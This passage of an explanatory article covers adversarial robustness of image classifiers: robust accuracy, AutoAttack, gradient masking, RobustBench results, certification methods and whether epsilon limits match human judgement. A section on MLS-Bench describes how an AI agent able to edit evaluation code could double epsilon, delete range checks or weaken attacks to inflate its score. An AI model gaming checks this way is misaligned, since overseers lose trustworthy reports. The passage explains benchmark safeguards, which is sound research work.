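| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

In both rows, the union accuracy almost equals the lowest accuracy for a single norm, so nearly every image that withstood the strongest attack also withstood the others. The limits determine which attack is strongest. The L1 attack lowers accuracy the most in the first row and the least in the second, where the other two limits are larger.

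Training against all three norms lowers accuracy. With the same penalty and type of network, but training only against L-infinity changes at 8/255, Jin and colleagues reached 84.2% accuracy on clean images and 49.5% under L-infinity attack. The network trained for all three norms scored 9 points lower on clean images and 6 points lower under L-infinity attack. These differences are only a rough estimate of the effect, because the training methods also differed in other ways.

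*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports union accuracy on two 100-class datasets for a system that sends each image to a mixture of specialised networks. The system reached 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.9% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, it reached 39.7%, compared with 37.5%, and its accuracy on clean images was 73.6%.

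## How is it established whether a classifier has such images?

A single feasible image that the classifier mislabels proves that the clean image has an adversarial example. A failed search doesn't prove that it has none, because the attacker may have looked in the wrong part of the feasible set. Proving that there are none requires a certificate, which is a proof that the classifier labels every feasible image correctly.

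Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have no adversarial example. For n test images x_1 to x_n, write F(x_j) for the feasible set of x_j at a given ε. Then

robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of images x_j with min m(x′) ≥ 0, taken over all x′ in F(x_j))

where m is the margin. At ε = 0 the feasible set contains only the clean image, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

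Finding the exact minimum takes too long for most large networks, so evaluators instead find upper and lower limits on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 test images correctly and no attack finds an error near them. A verifier, a program that looks for certificates, then finds them for 550 of the 700. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is therefore between 55% and 70%, with 150 images undecided. Stronger attacks can lower the upper limit, and better verifiers can raise the lower one.

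Most published figures for robust accuracy are upper limits. Croce and Hein, for example, use the term for the percentage of images on which an attack finds no adversarial example. A robust accuracy of 70% measured this way shows only that the true value is 70% or less.

### Checking a reported example

The upper limit is valid only if every reported adversarial example really is one. An evaluator who receives an altered image x′ should check four things:

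1. *Label:* the classifier's label for x′, computed from the stored image, differs from the true label y.
2. *Distance:* no pixel value differs from the clean image by more than ε + τ.
3. *Range:* every pixel value lies between −τ and 1 + τ.
4. *Numbers:* no entry is "not a number" or infinite.

Here τ is a small tolerance for rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computed distance for a correctly clipped image can be slightly above 8/255. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows for this and adds only 0.00026 levels. A tolerance of 0.01 would be far too large, since it adds 2.55 levels to a limit of 8. Evaluators can make the label check stricter by clipping the image to its feasible set before running the classifier on it.

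If an example fails a check, the evaluator should discard it and treat the clean image as undecided, because a valid example may still exist and a corrected attack may find it.

The standard software reports several of these values automatically. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the RobustBench project's documentation, shows a run at ε = 8/255 on [0,1]. At the end, the program prints the largest change as 0.03137 (8/255 rounded to five decimal places), the number of "not a number" values as zero, and the pixel range as 0 to 1. Before attacking, it also prints the accuracy on clean images. If that accuracy is far below the network's published value, the evaluator has probably mixed up the labels or prepared the images wrongly, and the errors found afterwards mean little.

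### AutoAttack and the worst-case count

When researchers test their own defence, they have to choose an attack, its step size and its loss, and a bad choice makes the defence look strong. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack so that evaluators wouldn't have to tune anything:

| Attack | Needs | Aim | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | gradients | raise the cross-entropy loss | one run of 100 steps |
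| Targeted Auto-PGD | gradients | raise one wrong class above the true one | nine target classes, 100 steps each |
| Targeted FAB | gradients | find the smallest change that causes an error | nine target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | scores only | lower the margin by random search | one run of 5,000 queries |

The four attacks have different weaknesses, so one may find an error that the others miss.

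An image survives AutoAttack only if all four attacks fail on it. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, write this rule as a maximum. Let Q_i(x) be 1 if attack i finds an adversarial example for x and 0 otherwise. For a set of m attacks,

Q(x) = max(Q_1(x), …, Q_m(x))

When an evaluator combines several attacks, each image has to count as an error if any attack succeeds on it, and only then can the results be averaged. For example, a classifier gets all 100 test images right, attack A finds errors for images 1 to 40, and attack B finds errors for images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but together they leave 30%. Reporting the lower of the two separate accuracies would therefore give twice the combined accuracy.

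Each attack needs to run only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. The example in RobustBench's documentation uses 50 CIFAR-10 images and two of the four attacks. The network classifies 46 clean images correctly. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss finds adversarial examples for 19 of these, leaving 27, and Auto-PGD with the scaled margin finds one more, leaving 26. The accuracy under attack is 26/50, or 52%. Ordinary PGD from the Foolbox library had left 29 images, or 58%. With all four attacks and the full test set, the documentation gives 59.53% for the same network. The two-attack figure can be lower despite using fewer attacks because, with only 50 images, chance alone typically shifts the result by about seven percentage points.

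Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. They measured a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two of the networks, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Many of these papers had tested their defences with PGD or a weaker attack.

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack is smaller on networks that are known to be robust, but it doesn't vanish. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list both results for four ImageNet networks at ε = 4/255, measured on the same 1,000 images:

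| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

AutoAttack misses errors too. Liu and colleagues wrote a program, AutoAE, that builds a set of attacks automatically. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that give the most new successes per step. Each addition tends to help less than the last, because the earlier attacks have already found the easy errors. Because of these diminishing returns, the finished set provably achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same candidate attacks and total number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the network and images used to build the set, and it does not cover errors that none of the candidate attacks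 can find.

Two sets of attacks, one for L-infinity and one for L2, were each built using a single CIFAR-10 network and run without adjustment on 45 leading defences. On 29 of these, the new attacks gave a lower accuracy than any earlier evaluation. More than half of the best available accuracy figures were therefore too high, even though the networks had already been tested with AutoAttack.

### When the gradient hides the errors

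A defence can make gradient attacks fail without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. The gradient is zero, random or misleading at the points the attacker tries, so the search fails to find the misclassified images in the feasible set.

Very large scores are the simplest cause, because they can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. Suppose a network has two classes and the true one leads by 120 points. The wrong class then has a probability of about e⁻¹²⁰, or 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both the probability and the gradient as zero. Dividing all scores by 10 reduces the lead to 12 and raises the probability to 6 × 10⁻⁶. The gradient is still small, but its sign is usable again. The network's adversarial examples stay the same.

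Croce and Hein showed on a published CIFAR-10 defence that the scale of a classifier's scores can affect how well PGD works. They ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 after dividing the scores by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD was largely ineffective. Rescaling alone made the measurement of robustness much more accurate.

*RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the public benchmark, excludes three kinds of defence because they often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much:

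- *Classifiers with zero gradients.* If a network rounds its input or its internal values coarsely, small pixel changes have no effect on the scores until they cross a threshold.
- *Randomised classifiers.* If the network adds fresh noise each time it runs, the gradient from one run may not fit the next. The label of an image can also vary between runs, so condition 1 of the definition no longer has a fixed answer.
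- *Classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each image.* To get the correct gradient, the attacker has to differentiate through every step of the loop.

These exclusions make the test more reliable but leave some defences unranked, including some that may be robust. The benchmark makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees, and its organisers say they may lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test for the excluded defences appears.

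Evaluators can detect some gradient masking by running the attack at a very large ε. At ε = 0.5, an attack can change every image to the same grey image. The classifier gives that image only one label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with equal numbers of test images. If the measured robust accuracy is 30%, the attack has missed errors on at least a fifth of the images, and there is little reason to trust its results at 8/255. Passing this test doesn't rule out masking, because the gradients may guide the attack well at ε = 0.5 but still fail close to the clean image.

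### The RobustBench standings

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy known for each. AutoAttack provides the starting figure, and the organisers accept lower figures from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence. They especially want adaptive attacks on networks for which AutoAttack warns that its result may be too high.

Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the project's files to 31 March 2025. At that point, these networks led the L-infinity lists in the documentation, with undefended networks shown for comparison:

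| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with a method called MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the leading network mislabels 632 clean images, and attacks find adversarial examples for another 1,997, so about one in five of the images it classifies correctly is known to be vulnerable. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, a harder task with 100 classes, the leading network for that dataset reached 75.22% accuracy on clean images and 42.66% under attack.

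Robust accuracy has improved steadily but slowly since the first lists. In RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a version of the website from about the end of 2020, the leading CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 65.87%. In March 2025 the same network was in 13th place, about eight percentage points behind the new leader. The 2020 list also includes several published defences that had failed. One had a clean accuracy of 93.79% and a robust accuracy of 0.26%. Another had a clean accuracy of 91.03% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%, no better than an undefended network.

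Even small differences in ε matter when comparing classifiers. Several papers in the 2020 list used an ε of 0.031, or about 7.9 pixel levels, instead of 8/255, which is exactly 8. Their networks therefore faced slightly weaker attacks than the others, and the list has a warning footnote beside each of their entries.

Small differences in rank can also depend on the choice of test images. According to its documentation, RobustBench evaluates ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, and the top two networks, at 59.68% and 59.56%, differ by six images. Reznik and colleagues loaded the same kind of network as the second-placed Swin-L from RobustBench, and it scored 62.3% on their 1,000 images. ConvNeXt-L also scored higher on their sample, at 60.1% compared with 58.48% on RobustBench. Both networks did slightly better on the sample's clean images too, so the sample was probably a little easier. With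 1,000 images, a difference of one or two percentage points can easily be due to chance, even if every attack works perfectly.

### A claimed gain that turned into a loss

MeanSparse, a defence published in June 2024, shows how a record based on AutoAttack can disappear. It modifies a network already trained to resist attacks by suppressing small variations in each unit's output around its average. Its developers argued that these variations matter little for ordinary accuracy but help an attacker.

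They applied it to two leading networks and reported small gains under AutoAttack. RobustBench's documentation later listed lower values for the same combinations:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | Claimed with MeanSparse | Later RobustBench figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet at 4/255 | 59.56% | 59.64% | 58.92% |

On CIFAR-10, re-measurement turned a claimed gain of 1.01 points into a loss of 2.13, which implies that at least 314 more test images have adversarial examples than the developers' evaluation had found. On ImageNet, the claimed gain was only 0.08 points, or four images out of 5,000, and after re-measurement the modified network was 0.64 points behind the original. The lower figures take precedence because a valid adversarial example outweighs AutoAttack's failure to find one.

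Gradient masking is a plausible explanation. Suppose a unit's average output is 1.0 and the defence replaces every value between 0.8 and 1.2 with 1.0. If the unit's output is 1.1, a small change to it has no effect on later layers, so the gradient through the unit is zero. Raising the output to 1.3 would have an effect, but the attacker can't tell that from the gradient. One remedy is to compute the gradient on the network without the defence, then test the resulting images on the network with it.

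The later figures remove the evidence that MeanSparse makes networks more robust. They don't prove that it makes them less robust, because the values for the unmodified networks are also upper limits, which an equally strong attack might lower. The pattern holds for newer combinations. When MeanSparse was added to the WideResNet that leads the CIFAR-10 list, the listed robust accuracy was 73.10%, compared with 73.71% without it.

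### Interval bounds

A certificate has to cover every feasible point at once. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit in the network, layer by layer. It starts from the feasible intervals of the pixels. For a weighted sum z = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d + b,

- the highest value uses the upper end of x_i where w_i is positive and the lower end where it is negative
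- the lowest value uses the opposite ends

Most image networks then apply a ReLU, h = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. If z lies between l and u, then h lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). These intervals are the input to the next layer. After the last layer, the verifier computes a lower bound on the true class's lead over each wrong class. If all of these bounds are positive, the image has no adversarial example.

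A network with two pixel values and one ReLU unit shows how this works and what the pixel range contributes. Let the clean image be (0.05, 0.95), let ε be 0.1, and let

z = x_2 − x_1 − 0.8
h = max(0, z)
m = 0.25 − h − 0.5x_1

where m is the margin. At the clean image, z and h are 0.1 and the margin is 0.125, so the label is correct.

| Quantity | Ignoring the range | Within the range |
|---|---|---|
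| x_1 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.15 |
| x_2 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.85 to 1 |
| z | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| h | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Lower bound on m from intervals | −0.125 | −0.025 |
| True minimum of m | −0.025 | 0.05 |

Without the pixel range, no certificate is possible, because the classifier mislabels the point (−0.05, 1.05). Within the range, every feasible image gets the right label, but the interval method still can't prove it. Its bound of −0.025 combines the highest value of h, which requires x_1 = 0, with the highest value of 0.5x_1, which requires x_1 = 0.15, and no image has both. The bound is loose because the method treats the two terms as independent when both depend on the same pixel. In a deep network, this looseness accumulates over many layers.

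A negative bound therefore doesn't show that an adversarial example exists. Only a misclassified feasible image can show that. Interval bounds are still useful because computing them takes little more work than running the network on an ordinary image.

### Exact verification

Exact methods find the true minimum by treating each ReLU as a switch. If the unit is on, h equals z, and if it is off, h equals zero. In either case the network in the example is linear, and the minimum is easy to find:

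- *On:* m = 1.05 − x_2 + 0.5x_1, which is lowest at (0, 1), where it is 0.05.
- *Off:* m = 0.25 − 0.5x_1, which is lowest at x_1 = 0.15, where it is 0.175.

The lower of the two is 0.05. It is positive, so the image has no adversarial example at ε = 0.1.

Mixed-integer programming hands this problem to a general solver, which looks for the best value of a linear formula when some variables must be whole numbers. The switch is a variable a that can be only 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

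h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h to equal z. When a = 0, the first and third force h to be zero. In the example, l is −0.1 and u is 0.2, so the last two inequalities become h ≤ 0.2a and h ≤ z + 0.1(1 − a). The solver minimises m subject to these inequalities, the linear formulas for z and m, and the limits on each pixel.

Tjeng and colleagues used this approach in MIPVerify. They restrict the search to valid inputs, so the solver can't return pixel values below 0 or above 1. For a network with several classes, the verifier either minimises the true class's lead over each wrong class separately or adds more switches to select the highest-scoring wrong class. Bu and colleagues later found that MIPVerify's counterexamples were no longer misclassified after rounding.

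Exact verification is slow because the number of cases can double with every ReLU. Thirty undecided switches allow about a billion combinations, although a good solver rules out many at once. Interval bounds help by fixing some switches in advance. If the upper bound u is zero or less, the unit is always off, and if the lower bound l is zero or more, it is always on. The pixel range can fix more switches. If the constant in the example were −1.05 instead of −0.8, the highest z would be −0.05 within the range and 0.05 without it. The unit would always be off for valid images, but a verifier that ignored the range would still have to consider both cases.

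Many modern verifiers combine faster bounds with splitting. *Linear bound propagation* encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines instead of giving it a fixed interval. In the example, within the pixel range, h is never above (2/3)(z + 0.1). Substituting this into the margin gives

m ≥ 0.717 − 0.667x_2 + 0.167x_1

which is at least 0.05 over the feasible set. This proves the result in one step, because the formula keeps both uses of x_1 together. In larger networks the lines are usually too loose at first. The verifier then divides the problem into smaller cases, for example by fixing a switch, and computes tighter bounds for each. This is called branch and bound. If the program runs out of time with some cases unresolved, the image remains undecided.

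### How much do certified results vary?

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether networks trained in the same way have similar certified shares. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Each network reached about 99.4% accuracy on clean images. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds and branch and bound, and it won the field's annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

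| ε | Average certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points, but at one setting the share of images certified differed by 83 points between the best and worst networks. Networks that score about the same on a standard test can therefore behave very differently under a small L-infinity change.

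They repeated the experiment with networks trained to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. The training target was 84% accuracy. As ε rose from 0.0003 to 0.0009, the average certified share fell from 77.3% to 39.1%, with a standard deviation between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compare this with 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness without confidence intervals. The largest gains in those papers range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, including 2.7 points for Lai and colleagues in 2025 and 8 points for Hu and colleagues in 2026. All are smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset, and Le and Cao conclude that the claimed improvements are "likely unconvincing".

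That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The ten networks had ordinary training, whereas networks in papers on certified robustness are often trained specifically to make certification easier and may vary much less. Le and Cao also chose values of ε across which the average certified share falls from high to low, where small differences between networks have a large effect. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.006 to 0.008 lowers the average by 59 points. The recommendation to train with several seeds and report the spread is sound even if the comparison is unfair to some of the 11 papers.

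The certified share depends on the verifier as well as the network. An image may lack a certificate because it has an adversarial example or because the verifier ran out of time. Running attacks on the uncertified images would distinguish some of these cases. If the attacks found errors for nearly all of them, the variation across seeds would come from the networks rather than the verifier. If they found few, some seeds might just produce networks that are harder to verify.

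It is also unclear what scale ε is on, because Le and Cao normalise their images but give ε as a bare decimal. If an ε of 0.007 applies to pixel values in [0,1], it equals 1.8 levels of an 8-bit image. If it applies after division by MNIST's usual standard deviation of about 0.31, it equals only 0.55 levels, and the clean image is the only 8-bit image in the feasible set. Their formal condition requires only that the network's prediction stays the same, not that it is correct, which hardly matters for networks with 99.4% accuracy. The condition also lets pixel values leave the valid range, which could matter more because most MNIST pixels are black and any decrease would make them invalid.

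A high certified share on one set of images doesn't always carry over to another. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. Picking the seed with the best certified share on a test set could therefore give a disappointing result on new images, though the certificates remain valid for the images they cover, whichever seed is picked.

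Even a completed proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, but networks compute with rounded ones, and the results can differ if the margin is close to zero. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark by Manino and colleagues, designed to expose such errors, in which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong. They also report that in the 2025 verification competition, the same test could give different results on different hardware. A certificate with a minimum margin of 0.05 is much safer against such errors than one with a minimum margin of 10⁻⁷.

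### When AI agents write the attacks and defences

Researchers also test whether AI agents can invent better methods in this area, but an agent that can change the test can raise its score without inventing anything. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 140 machine learning research tasks. Eight are in "Trustworthy Learning", which covers attacks, robust training, privacy and unlearning (making a model forget particular data).

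In each task, the agent can edit only the component under study, such as the training objective, and the evaluation code is frozen. For an L-infinity attack, that code would need to include the checks on label, distance and range. An agent that could edit it might double ε or delete the range check and appear to have found a much stronger attack. An agent working on a defence could instead weaken the attack used to measure it. Freezing the code doesn't prevent gradient masking, because the agent could still produce a network that has adversarial examples but on which the fixed attack fails.

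Two other rules address problems that also affect human researchers. Tasks whose scores vary noticeably between seeds must use several seeds. Each task also has at least three evaluation settings, and the final score is the geometric mean of their scores, so a method that scores zero in one setting scores zero overall. Across all 140 tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that agents did not reliably match the best human-designed methods and were better at tuning existing methods than inventing new ones. The models they ran on the full set included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which their developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

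## Does the definition pick out the errors that matter?

The definition can go wrong in two ways. It can count a reasonable label as an error, because an altered image within ε of the clean one may no longer show the same thing. It can also miss a clear error, because a change that nobody would notice may exceed ε. How often each happens depends on ε, which researchers have mostly chosen by looking at images.

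### Where the usual limits come from

For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues at least gave a reason for their ε of 0.25. Each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, so a classifier should be able to handle changes to pixel values within a range 0.5 wide. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 without deriving it, and that value became the standard.

The ink argument works just as well for ε = 0.3. A pure black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a pure white one can fall no lower than 0.7, so a program that turns every value below 0.5 black and every other value white recovers the original digit exactly. But if all the pixels start out pure black or white, the same program works for any ε below 0.5, so the argument gives no reason to choose 0.3 over 0.45. It also only covers what a program can recover from the pixel values, which may differ from what a person sees.

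The reasoning is weaker for photographs. Kurakin and colleagues tried limits from 2 to 128 levels on ImageNet, then kept to 16 or fewer because they judged that people see such changes as slight noise, if at all. They also gave the practical reason that 16 levels already produced many errors. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed changes to capture how similar two images look, and chose 8 levels for CIFAR-10, also without deriving the number. The limit for ImageNet is now usually 4 levels, which Reznik and colleagues adopt because RobustBench uses it.

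A shared convention has value, since it lets researchers compare results. It doesn't show that the label stays true throughout the feasible set.

### Why epsilon must stay below one half

At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, which is wrong for images from every other class. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of the largest class, which is 0.1% for a test set with 1,000 equally common classes. If pixels must take whole 8-bit values, the midpoint of 127.5 isn't available, so the attacker needs ε = 128/255, slightly more than 0.5.

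Mądry and colleagues use this limit to criticize an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That paper's only attack was the fast gradient sign method, which missed errors that must exist.

Smaller values of ε can cause the same conflict between two particular images. Suppose x and x′ have different labels and their L-infinity distance is D. The image halfway between them is valid and is at distance D/2 from both. If D/2 is at most ε, this image is feasible for both, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one. No classifier can then be robust on both.

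### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), checked whether real datasets contain such conflicts. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (a dataset of house numbers), and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. For each training and test image, they measured the L-infinity distance to the nearest training image with a different label. Apart from a few very noisy examples, the classes were far enough apart to avoid conflicts at commonly used values of ε.

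A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists for these images, at least in theory. If every pair of differently labelled images is more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give any picture the label of the nearest image in the dataset. A point within ε of a clean image is more than ε from every image with another label, so the classifier is right throughout the feasible set. Building it requires knowing the test images in advance, so this isn't a method for training a network. But its existence means that overlap between the classes can't explain why trained networks fail.

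However, separation under the L-infinity norm is a weak condition. At ε = 8/255, two images count as separated if even one of their 3,072 pixel values differs by more than 16 levels, and two unrelated photographs almost always differ by that much somewhere. The measurement also covers only pictures in the dataset, so it can't show whether the feasible set of a 3 contains another picture that people would read as a 5.

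*OCCAM* (2024) later found that images from different classes of the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset are typically some distance apart under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. These distances are between the internal features that networks compute from the images, so they can't be compared with an ε on pixel values.

### Digits that people read differently

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for a kind of image that the datasets lack. The image had to be within ε of a clean digit and look like a different digit to people, while the classifier kept its original answer. They call this an invariance adversarial example. Unlike in the usual case, the classifier is wrong because it doesn't change its label.

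Their program takes a clean digit and searches the dataset for digits of other classes. It rotates and shifts these slightly, picks the one that comes closest to the clean digit, and moves the clean digit towards it as far as ε allows. The researchers ran it on 100 random MNIST test images. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand, with an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The class of an altered digit counted as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

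| Limit | Method | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

The volunteers were reliable. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 clean digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

At the standard limit of 0.3, some allowed change alters the true label of at least 21% of the sampled digits. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 79% on that sample, because the definition would count its agreement on the other digits as errors. The networks in the MNIST contest, which kept more than 88% accuracy under attack, may be too stable by human standards. The handmade digits at 0.4 suggest that the 21% figure understates the problem, since a person editing by hand found far more label changes than the program did.

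The researchers then tested networks on the digits whose human label had changed. At a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD never did. These percentages come from few images, but the trend held when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger limits matched the human label less often, and even those trained at limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

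Certificates don't help here. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proof of at least 87% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network returned the original test label 96% of the time and the label people gave the altered picture 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on pictures that people now read as a different digit. If the handmade sample is typical, 88% of digits can be altered within the limit so that people read them differently. At least 75% of the test set would then be both certified and changeable in this way, and for each of those digits the proof would guarantee that the network disagrees with people about the altered version.

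### Photographs that people get wrong too

MNIST's limit is unusually large, so the result may not carry over to photographs, but Tramèr and colleagues cite several signs that it might. A change of 16 levels, four times the usual ImageNet limit, can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and ImageNet has classes for both. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25 levels, about three times the usual limit, reliably fooled human labellers in a 2018 study.

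Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 levels. Their own network, the most robust known at the time, misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images when attacked with AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions, and the three people also labelled the clean versions. All four marked each answer as high or low confidence.

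People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had added a recognisable object of another class. The other invalid images didn't clearly show anything.

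The headline estimate that people would label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images correctly assumes that they would get every one of the 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody checked. It implies an accuracy of about 64% on the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues caution that the attack targeted the network, so the figure doesn't show how people would do against an attack aimed at them. The three labellers, all from the team that ran the experiment, are a small and unusual sample, and the researchers have put some of the images in a public quiz to collect more answers.

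Some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack. Removing the 632 images that the network misclassified even when clean leaves 1,997 adversarial examples, of which between 95 and 727 (5% to 36%) are invalid. Even at 36%, nearly two thirds of the errors are on images that people can still identify, so most of the errors that meet the definition at 8/255 are real mistakes. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, still far below the human estimate of 96.46% on the same images.

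Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on synthetic data of varying quality and extrapolated the results. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to their human estimate, and that reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. They conclude that perfect robustness is impossible, which is too strong if it refers to the definition itself. The distances between classes allow for a classifier that keeps answering "horse" even when a perturbed image of a horse looks like a dog. Such a classifier could score 100% under the definition, but it would disagree with people about those images.

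The share of invalid images probably grows as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that changes computed on a robust network fool people more easily than those computed on an ordinary one. An ordinary network fails on nearly every image after a change that people can't see. Once a network resists those changes, the attacker has to alter what the picture shows. A gain in accuracy under attack from 70% to 75% may therefore mean less than a gain from 40% to 45%, because more of the images newly counted as correct could be ones on which the network should have changed its answer.

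### Harmless changes outside the limit

The definition also excludes changes that a person would barely notice. Shifting an MNIST digit one pixel to the right turns the black pixels just beyond its right-hand edge white. Those values change by 1.0, more than three times the limit of 0.3. In a photograph of a dark roof at level 40 against a sky at level 230, a one-pixel shift can change values along the roofline by 190 levels, almost 24 times the CIFAR-10 limit of 8. A small rotation has much the same effect. Brightening the whole picture by 10 levels also exceeds the limit, without changing what the picture shows.

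A network can therefore have a certificate for every test image and still mislabel an image shifted by one pixel. Such errors do not affect its robust accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against an attacker that first rotated and shifted the digit a little and then added noise within ε. Training a network to withstand both became harder as ε grew, as one would expect if a large ε allows changes that give the digit a new meaning. These networks agreed with people on the altered digits more often than networks trained against noise alone, but less often than an undefended network.

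To fix both faults, a measure of distance would have to place every picture of a cat closer to a given cat picture than any picture of something else, and do the same for every other class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any new picture, because the picture would be closest to the example from its own class. So nobody should expect a simple formula to match human judgement exactly, and every norm, including L-infinity, has this failing.

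A single ε can't fit all images, because the smallest change that gives a clean image a new meaning differs from image to image. If ε is below that size, the classifier may still fail under larger harmless changes. If ε is above it, the definition counts a new label as an error even when the picture has become something else. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend dropping invalid images from the benchmark, which deals with the second problem but requires people to look at the images.

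### Would a real attacker respect the limit?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues raise a different objection to the rules in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They accept that researchers may study many sets of rules for attackers, including some with no realistic counterpart. But they argue that anyone who studies a set of rules *as a security problem* should give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker that it fits. A rough outline would be enough, and they regard an honest attempt at one as the bare minimum.

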